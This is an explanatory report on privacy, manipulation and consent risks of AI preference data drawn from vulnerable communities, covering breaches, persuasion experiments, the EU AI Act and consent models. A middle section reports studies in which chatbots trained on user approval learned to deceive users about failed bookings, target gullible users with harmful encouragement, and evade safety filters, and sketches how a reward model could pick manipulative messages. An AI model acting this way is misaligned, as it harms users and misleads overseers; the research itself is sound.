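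Data-labelling companies have exposed information about the people who work for them. In June 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some documents listed contractors' private email addresses and named workers whom the company suspected of cheating. Others described confidential work for clients such as Meta and Google. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly. The report did not show that anyone had used the files to harm a contractor.

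Mercor, which hires professionals to train and evaluate AI models, confirmed a security incident in spring 2026. Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI companies use, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data. A company like this may hold applicants' identity details and recorded interviews alongside their work, so a breach could reveal who is behind each contributor code, even if the AI developer never learns contributors' names.

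### New purposes inside the same company

A company can also keep the data but change how it uses them. Under European law, a new purpose must be compatible with the original one or have its own legal basis, and the company must tell people about it first. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can penalise a company that breaks its own promises. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for using phone numbers and email addresses to target advertising after asking users for them to secure their accounts. A company faces fewer obstacles if it openly changes its policy for data it has not yet collected.

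Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they saw on Facebook and Instagram. It notified users, but those who talked to the assistant could not opt out. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or ethnicity to select advertisements. This removes the most obvious danger, but an advertising system can still learn from topics that correlate with those traits, such as recipes without alcohol.

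OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that it would not sell conversations to advertisers or place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and that users could turn off personalisation. However, if a company pays to reach people asking about debt and a user clicks on its advertisement, the company can still guess what that user was discussing.

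These changes matter most for feedback from a chatbot's own users. A thumbs-down on an answer may be stored in the same account as the user's name, contacts and advertising profile. Someone who rates answers through Prolific is harder to reach with an advertisement, because the developer normally knows her only by a code.

### From similar records to preference data

These cases support the worry by analogy, since in none of them did anyone use alignment preference data to watch or target a community. Governments and companies have repeatedly found new uses for records about vulnerable people, and the attacks on released datasets and models show that preference records contain information someone could use.

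A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety, because secondary use can stay hidden for a long time. Seltzer and Anderson reported the Secret Service disclosure 64 years after it happened. People may never learn which data a landlord or advertiser used in a decision about them.

Suppose developers had run 100 collections from vulnerable groups and no misuse had come to light. If every misuse became public, this record would make a misuse rate above about 3% per collection unlikely, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If only one misuse in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with a rate of nearly 30%. A clean record is better evidence against large, visible abuses, such as mass arrests, than against quiet ones. It is also weak evidence about the future, because most collections that seek out minority views are only a few years old.

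### Why someone might prefer other data

Anyone who wants to find or influence a community can choose among several kinds of records, and preference data is often not the most useful.

| Records | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Shows where people live, worship and meet | Doesn't show what they think |
| Purchases | Covers many people over many years | Reveals beliefs only indirectly |
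| Social media | Links opinions to names and friends | People hide views that could endanger them |
| Preferences | Can record private views on chosen subjects, next to faith or politics | Covers few people and soon goes out of date |

The immigration cases are good evidence that an enforcement agency first wants data that helps it find people. ICE sought addresses and dates of birth. A file of opinions about chatbot answers would not have helped its agents find people, but location data would. In 2021, *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available app data to trace a senior American priest's phone to gay bars, and he resigned. A government that can buy such data has little reason to fight a developer in court for 200 people's ratings.

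Preference data is more attractive to someone who already has a list of people and wants to know what they believe. Contributors answer questions about subjects they might never discuss online, such as policing, faith or medicine, and their responses are easy to compare because they choose between fixed answers. The records are especially useful if the community posts little in public. The owner of a large purchase database can also use them to work out which habits to search for.

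## How preference data can be used to persuade or manipulate

Once someone has a list of people to reach, preference data could help them decide what to say. An outsider can use a model of a group's preferences to pick messages its members will like. Manipulation can also arise without an outsider, when a developer trains a chatbot to win its users' approval and some users approve of answers that harm them.

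### Choosing messages with a model of the group

An outsider who has a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, needs only three steps.

1. Ask a language model to write many versions of a message.
2. Score each version with a reward model trained on the group's preferences.
3. Send the version with the highest score.

A language model simulating a member of the group could do the scoring instead. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) includes a suitable prompt. It contains one person's answers to a long list of survey questions and an instruction to score an advertisement as that person would. A preference record with a profile and comments could replace the survey answers.

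These simulations are still rough. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, researchers trained small language models on the survey answers of different American groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, models trained with the best method picked their own group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29% before training.

Suppose a seller of worthless remedies scores four messages with a reward model trained on ratings from a small religious minority. The last column, which the seller cannot see, shows how much each message would raise the share of members who believe the remedy works. All the numbers are invented.

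| Message | Reward score | Chance that a member prefers it to the list of ingredients | Rise in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's story | 1.8 | 83% | 2 points |
| A doctor's endorsement | 0.9 | 67% | 4 points |
| A list of ingredients | 0.2 | – | 1 point |
| A warning that hospital drugs are dangerous | −0.5 | 33% | 6 points |

The percentages come from the Bradley–Terry formula. The seller sends the grandmother's story because it scores highest, although the warning would have convinced three times as many people.

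A message with a high preference score may not change anyone's beliefs. People often like messages they already agree with, and a frightening message may affect them even if they dislike it. The reward model may also score advertisements inaccurately, because the contributors compared a chatbot's answers rather than advertisements. Picking the highest-scoring message out of hundreds makes this worse, because it favours messages whose scores are too high. But a message can do harm without changing beliefs, since members who enjoy the grandmother's story may read the seller's next message too.

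### Does a well-liked message persuade?

Campaign designers have long tested messages by asking people how persuasive they find them. A 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes.

If the same correlation of 0.41 held between messages, choosing by rating would work fairly well. The highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The best-rated of 12 messages would therefore be about 0.41 × 1.63 = 0.67 standard deviations more persuasive than an average one.

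*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that correlations between individuals' scores cannot establish whether the messages people rate more highly are more persuasive. For example, people who already trust herbal medicine might rate every advertisement for it highly and be easy to convince, while sceptics rate them all poorly and are hard to convince. Ratings and beliefs would then rise together across people, even if the highest-rated advertisement were the least persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats ratings and persuasion as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

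In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and asked 20 simulated people to choose between pairs of messages. They then trained the models on the winning messages. In a test with real people, participants said in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) that a trained model's product description would make them more likely to buy, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated audiences can predict what people say they like, but El and Zou did not measure purchases or beliefs.

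The trained models also tended to mislead more often, although they were told to stay truthful. For example, one model misrepresented the product in 2.60% of its sales pitches, up from 2.28% before training. The abstract reports a much larger increase of 188.6% in disinformation on social media, but that figure is for only one model, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

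### Debates with personal information

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether personal information helps a model change someone's mind. They had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

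Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal information than against a human without it. News reports often described this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64% of the time. That figure converts the same odds to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644) and leaves out cases where the two were equally persuasive.

This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it does not show that the information helped. The fairer test compares GPT-4 with and without the personal information. The original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and revised the figure to P = 0.07. They estimate that personal information raised the odds by 48.7%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise.

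An earlier study, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, although both kinds changed opinions. One explanation it suggests is that GPT-4 misjudged what members of narrow demographic groups believe. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), the researchers said that better models or different methods might make personalisation work.

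If GPT-4 failed because its assumptions about small groups were wrong, preference data from those groups could correct them. The weak results for demographic profiles therefore do not rule out a larger effect from a community's own preference data.

### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, compared personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 models.

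The researchers also built a message selector like the seller's, but with different training data. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted opinion change, open models | 2.32 points |
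| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 points |
| Selecting replies by predicted opinion change, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average conversation without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 points. They tried three ways to personalise, including a reward model that used the participant's starting opinion, their explanation of it and nine demographic and political details. None added more than one point. This is much stronger evidence than the debate experiment because the sample is so large, but it concerns individual profiles in Britain, not the preferences of a small community.

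The results show that selecting messages by score can help persuade people when the scores predict changes of opinion. Ordinary preference records do not show whether an answer changed anyone's opinion, because nobody asks contributors what they believed before and after reading it. An outsider could find out by surveying members of the group, but would then need less from the original dataset.

The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a side effect of making more claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

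In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues trained a small model on persuasive arguments, then on pairs in which one argument had changed readers' opinions more than the other. Among 835 American participants, the first stage made the model more persuasive, but the second added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse. In their study, training a model to copy successful conversations helped little, while choosing replies by score helped more. The two studies' methods differ too much to say why the results differ, but preference training evidently does not make every model more persuasive.

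### Evidence from 2026

The most persuasive recent AI systems do not seem to need a model of the group they are persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, and the models won largely by providing more of it, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could rarely tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims.

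Most of the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. However, a scammer may need to influence only one decision. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

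### Were vulnerable groups in the experiments?

The large experiments recruited general samples of adults online. These samples must have included some disabled people, migrants and members of religious minorities, but the researchers did not recruit enough people from any of these groups to study it separately. None of the experiments used a community's preference records to persuade its members.

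In the 2026 study, which compared many subgroups, AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not volunteer for such a study may respond differently.

In a smaller experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied a potentially vulnerable group. They recruited 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 younger adults in Japan. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, and then read ChatGPT's argument against their answer. Depending on the version, 32% to 37% reversed their judgement.

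Older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to side with ChatGPT in the version of the trolley problem that involves pushing a man off a bridge. The researchers treat their statistical tests as exploratory, and everyone read a counterargument, so it is unclear how many would have changed their answer without one. Nobody in the study had a history of dementia. The result suggests that some older people are easier to sway, but it does not show whether preference data would help someone sway them.

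### When approval rewards manipulation

A model can learn to manipulate users even if nobody intends it to. Developers can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This training makes highly rated behaviour more common, whether users liked an answer because it helped them or because it flattered or deceived them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings:

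- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that it had worked or to talk users out of the trip.
- Users unsure about a risky act, such as trying a cigarette, gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
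- Users who asked political questions liked agreement. The model learned to support even extreme opinions.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. In these first tests, every user was "gameable", meaning harmful tactics could win their approval. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by varying the share of gameable users. The gameable users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users were independent.

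Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It could give different advice to two users whose situations were nearly identical except for the character traits that made one of them gameable. The effect persisted when the gameable users were not described as gullible in their backgrounds.

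### Why two per cent is enough

An invented example shows why a large majority of sensible users does not prevent this. Suppose honest advice earns a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable users, while harmful encouragement earns one from 30% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall approval rates are:

- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 20% = 69.0%
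- harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 90% = 31.2%
- honest advice for ordinary users and encouragement for gameable ones: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4%

Targeting comes out ahead by only 1.4 points. Ratings from the majority of users discourage the model from misleading that majority, but don't affect how it treats users it can distinguish from them.

Using paid contributors offers some protection against manipulation. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the contributor who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on contributors in general. This protection weakens when people rate replies in their own conversations, as PRISM participants did. Telling a model which community a user belongs to, as steerable pluralism may require, also gives it a cue it could use to treat members of that community differently.

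### The safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Four versions of this filter often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably. With a filter, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

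Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on flattery and toxicity. When the researchers asked models to reason before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so their reasoning could mislead developers too.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in the risky-advice setting was unrealistic, and they deliberately made the gameable users easy to influence. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The study shows that training a model for user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

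### What has happened in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it.

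This supports part of what Williams and colleagues found, because approval ratings helped push a real model towards flattery and the usual tests missed it. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and there is no evidence that the model flattered vulnerable users in particular. The fault was easy to notice because the model flattered so many people, and a model that flattered only a few might have stayed in use for longer.

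Later research found that people often approve of answers that may be bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. People who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

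In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but users rated conversations with more of this potential more favourably. A developer who trained on these ratings without correction would therefore reward conversations with more potential to distort, although the ratings do not show that training had made Claude manipulative.

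In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this small share was about 1.2 million people.

### Aligning a model to a group

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, released in August 2026, tested whether training a model on one group's opinions makes it more sycophantic (inclined to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy). It found no general increase.

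The researchers aligned four small models to each of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods, for a total of 156 combinations. In one, they told the model which group to represent, and in the other two, they trained it on the group's most common survey answers. They then measured seven kinds of sycophancy, such as affirming someone who had behaved badly or abandoning a correct answer when challenged.

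Models aligned to Republicans affirmed users less than before in all four cases, while those aligned to Democrats affirmed users more in three. However, the Democrat-aligned models also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged.

Changes in individual measures can cancel out in an average. With direct preference optimization, 9 of the 52 aligned models showed little overall change even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation. A developer that checks only a combined score could miss a change that matters to one community.

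Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. A model that has learned a group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it is no more sycophantic. The study also included no ethnic, religious or migrant groups, and trained each model only once for each group and method. Its results are a reason for developers to test every aligned model separately, but not to assume that alignment makes models manipulate the group they represent.

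### How the same knowledge can protect people

Knowing a group's preferences also helps a model serve that group. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models trained on users' preference data both to models without personalisation and to models given information about the user in a prompt. A health service could use such a model to explain a vaccine in terms that members of a minority find clear and respectful.

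The data could also help to protect people. A developer that knows how members of a community talk about debt or illness can test whether its chatbot gives them worse advice than it gives others. A community group could use a reward model to find out which kinds of scam would most appeal to its members, and warn them. Williams and colleagues' model used cues to identify whom to exploit, and a better-trained model could use the same cues to identify who needs more careful advice.

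Refusing to collect preference data would leave most of the risk of manipulation in place. Models can already persuade members of the general public without knowing much about them, and El and Zou simulated an audience without collecting new data from real people. The experiments suggest that individual profiles would do little to help an outsider persuade people, although how much a small community's records would help is unknown.

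This reply is convincing for data that a developer uses to improve and test its own model. It is weaker for a reward model that anyone can download, because a scammer can use it as easily as a community group can. Its strength also depends on what the ratings measure. People may prefer a personalised model because it helps them or because it flatters them, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which. A developer would learn more by asking contributors later whether the advice had turned out well.

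### What the EU's ban covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) applies only if a system meets all three of these conditions:

- It exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its purpose or effect is to distort the behaviour of that person, or of someone in that group, to a material degree.
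- This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers companies that sell or supply such a system as well as anyone who uses it professionally. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble lists people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people whose situation can make them vulnerable. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment, debt or migration status may also count. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely. A chatbot that took advantage of a lonely user might instead break Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation and deception whoever the victim is.

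The remedy seller would probably break the law if the messages exploited members' position as a minority and led them to stop taking medicine they needed. If each buyer only wasted a few euros, the harm might not be significant enough for the ban to apply. A chatbot that learned to exploit poor or disabled users could also fall under the ban even if nobody intended it, since a harmful effect is enough.

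The ban covers what an AI system does to people, so it does not stop a developer from collecting preference data or training a reward model on it. According to the preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The ban would be hard to apply to political persuasion, because a changed vote is not obviously a significant harm to the voter. However, separate EU rules restrict the use of sensitive data to target online political advertisements.

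A violation could be hard to prove. A buyer may not know that an AI system chose the message, and the seller may have kept no record of rejected versions. Experiments can show that a message changes opinions on average, but a regulator would have to show that the system exploited a particular vulnerability and was likely to cause serious harm.

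## What contributors agree to, and what consent can cover

The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only after someone has put a harmful AI system into use. Consent comes earlier, when a person decides whether to contribute. If she knows what will happen to her data and is free to say no, she can weigh the risks. But collectors often ask for agreement before they know how they or others will use the data, and some of the harm falls on people they never ask.

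### Five models of consent

Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because a blood sample, like a preference record, can stay useful for years after the original study. *To Share or Not to Share?* describes three approaches. Study-specific consent covers one stated purpose. Broad consent covers research that nobody has planned yet. Tiered consent lets people choose which uses to allow, so a contributor could let universities but not companies reuse her ratings. A fourth approach, dynamic consent, adds an online account where people can change their choices and learn about new uses.

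Collective consent means asking a community for permission as well as its individual members. The best-known standard is free, prior and informed consent, under which the community decides without pressure, before the project starts, and with a full account of it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies this standard to matters such as projects on Indigenous land, and some Indigenous peoples have since written their own principles and licences for data.

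| Model | What the collector asks for | When | Who decides | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study-specific | One stated use | Once | Each contributor | Taking part, often only until a deadline |
| Broad | Future research in general | Once | Each contributor | Future use, if the collector can still find the record |
| Tiered | Separate permission for each kind of use | Once | Each contributor | The same as for broad consent |
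| Dynamic | Separate permissions that stay open | At the start and as uses change | Each contributor | Any optional permission, for future use |
| Collective | A project that concerns the community | Before collection and before new uses | The community's representatives, usually alongside each contributor | Whatever the agreement allows, such as the return of data |

Wallace and Miola (2021), in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, note the view that broad consent is ethically robust. A participant can sensibly trust a university and its ethics committee to judge future studies, much as she trusts a bank with her savings without approving each loan. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* argues, however, that broad consent takes control away from the participant. The comparison with a bank also fails once the collector publishes the data,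 because nobody then judges future uses.

### The Havasupai dispute

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) recounts how their dispute with Arizona State University (ASU) began. In 1989, a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia among them.

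The tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. By 1992, researchers had taken blood from more than 200 people. *Health Law* (2011) reports that about 100 signed a form allowing research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Most had not finished high school, many spoke English as a second language, and all believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research.

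Markow reported in 1991 that the tribe's genes varied too little to link its diabetes to genetics. But researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon. In March 2003, Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission. She got no clear answer. A few days later, Martin told the tribal council that ASU might have mishandled the samples, and in May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

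The tribe and 52 of its members sued separately. Much of the litigation concerned whether they had given proper notice of their claims, and the parties settled before any trial on whether the later studies went beyond the donors' consent. In 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 people, an average of about $17,000 each. It also apologised and returned the samples (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010). Markow denied wrongdoing and argued that the settlement did not condemn the researchers. Mello and Wolf (2010) observe in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to future and possibly unrelated studies.

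Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* concedes that the form's wording would have permitted the later research, but argues that a form is only evidence of what people agreed to. It recommends tiered choices, partly because having to choose prompts people to ask questions. A donor who could have ticked "only diabetes research" would have left much clearer evidence of her wishes.

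Collective consent failed in this case because the council had approved only the diabetes study, and nobody went back to it when the purpose changed. AI developers could easily repeat the mistake. For example, a developer might ask a religious minority to help make medical answers more respectful, using a consent form that permits "research and model improvement". The same wording would cover a later study of what the community thinks of the police.

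### What PRISM's participants could foresee

In the consent form for PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told participants that their data would be released publicly under a numeric ID instead of a name. They promised not to disclose anyone's identity but warned that demographic details and written survey answers could identify people. Participants could answer "Prefer not to say" to demographic questions and had 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it by email.

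A careful reader could therefore foresee publication, but the form gave her little help in judging its risks. It compared the risks of taking part to those of using a service like ChatGPT. That comparison is reasonable for offensive or inaccurate answers, which the passage was about, but it is a poor guide to the risks of publication, because a ChatGPT user doesn't normally expect her conversations to appear in public beside her religion and country of birth. Someone who signed in late 2023 also couldn't easily have foreseen cheap AI agents that search the web for the person behind a transcript.

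The consent form described future uses as research. But the text participants wrote carries a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source. The dataset's terms also allow people to develop AI models with it. Some participants may be glad that their views could influence a commercial product, but the form had no question about commercial use.

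The terms forbid users of the dataset to identify participants. This gives the researchers grounds to object if a university or company tries. The open licence weakens the ban because it allows people to pass on copies to others who may never see the terms. A Creative Commons licence also cannot be revoked.

Data collection ended on 22 December 2023, so the last withdrawal window closed on 5 January 2024, before the dataset came out. The researchers could therefore keep withdrawn records out of the release, but no participant could see the published file before her 14 days ran out. After that window, Kirk and colleagues still promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying who she is. Because they did not collect names or contact details, a participant may have to give up her anonymity to the researchers to make this request. The researchers also cannot delete copies that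 others have downloaded.

### Anthropic's terms for interviews

A collector's terms can change quickly, as they did for Anthropic's interviews with Claude users. For sessions in December 2025, Anthropic told users it would use their answers for research, to improve its models and services, and to publish results. It also said that only its own staff with a need to know would have access, and that it would store the interviews for up to five years.

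For sessions completed on or after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also share the data with selected third parties, such as outside researchers or journalists. It may combine answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of how people use Claude, and analyse several interviews with the same person to see how that person's views change. It says it will share or publish responses only in line with any applicable choices users make during the session. This resembles tiered consent, although users' control depends on which choices a session offers.

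The Anthropic privacy policy for these interviews adds that the data includes associated account data and may be used to train models. Besides consent, the company cites scientific research and its "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that lets an organisation use personal data without asking the person if its reasons outweigh their interests and rights.

A user who read all this could foresee that a journalist might see her interview, but not which journalist or what that journalist already knew about her. She could also foresee that Anthropic might compare her answers with patterns in her use of Claude, though probably not what those patterns would suggest. And she agreed before the interviewer asked its follow-up questions, so she did not yet know what she would reveal. The dispute over released interviews from which Li identified scientists arose from the same problem.

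Anthropic did at least apply the new terms only to new sessions, so journalists did not gain access to what people interviewed in December had said under the old terms.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why people object to uses that a consent form technically allows. Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that every social setting has its own norms about what information is appropriate to reveal and who may pass it on to whom. A patient expects to tell her doctor about her depression, and expects the doctor to tell a specialist. Telling her employer would violate her privacy, even though the information is true and she gave it willingly.

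On this account, the researchers in the Havasupai case did wrong when they took blood from a health project the tribe had requested and used it to study the tribe's origins, no matter how broadly they had worded the consent form. The theory is harder to apply to preference data. People have had centuries to settle what doctors may repeat, but rating a chatbot's answers is a new activity with few established norms, so a collector has to ask contributors what they expect.

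In *An Investigation into Black and Brown Communities' Engagement with Data & Technology* (2025), Al-Haque, Thompson and colleagues asked 60 technology users how they felt about researchers and companies using their data. With consent, 36 were comfortable with or indifferent to research use, but 31 were uncomfortable with commercial use. Without consent, 46 were uncomfortable with research use and 51 with commercial use. Many also disliked giving consent once and never hearing what happened next. One participant wanted a "warning label" summarising the risks. Another called data collection a "necessary evil" because it can bring funding to vulnerable groups.

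The sample limits what can be concluded from these numbers. A community organisation that works on data equity helped recruit all the respondents, so they may have thought about data more than most people. Thirty-one were recruited at one local event. Thirty-eight were Black, most were women, and nobody was over 44. Even in a random sample, a result of 31 out of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too wide to show whether a majority of the wider population felt that way. There was no White comparison group, and the questions covered data in general rather than AI feedback.

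### Does dynamic consent work?

The best evidence on consent that people can later change comes from biobanks and genetic studies. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a health study of 13,393 adults in northern Italy. Participants can log in to change their choices about data sharing, further contact and what happens to their samples when they die. To take part, they must agree to give blood and let researchers draw up family trees, among other things. Participants said they valued being able to change their choices, but few did so.

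In *Evaluation of CTRL*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) tested a similar website with patients in an Australian heart study. Only 15.5% of those invited in person and 11.8% of those invited by email registered. Nobody came back to change a choice, even after the researchers notified 50 people that their data had been shared. The study found no detectable difference between users of the site and other patients in trust, regret or knowledge, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

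Where a website places consent questions affects how many people answer them. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analysed the choices of 18,212 Australians who took part in genetic screening. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future use or give broad consent, and only 23.5% answered any of the questions. About 23% of people completed them when they were on an optional page, compared with 75 of 86 people when they were part of sign-up and all 132 when staff sat with participants. Most people who skipped the optional page never opened it, so their not answering is weak evidence of whether they cared.

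Of those who did choose, 78.2% allowed universities to use their data, but only 33.7% allowed companies. The survey by Al-Haque and colleagues found the same pattern. This group was far larger and mostly of European ancestry, so distrust of companies is not peculiar to marginalized communities. If the 13,924 people who gave broad consent had felt the same way, about 9,200 of them would not have agreed to commercial use. They may have been less worried than the people who chose, but their answers to a single broad question cannot show whether they were.

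Altogether, 282 people changed their choices. About 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, but others followed a test result or the news that the website was closing. None of these studies was a randomised trial, so they cannot show whether dynamic consent leads to better decisions. They suggest that a developer would protect more people by asking clear questions at the start than by building an account that few will revisit.

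### Beliefs, health and sexuality in European law

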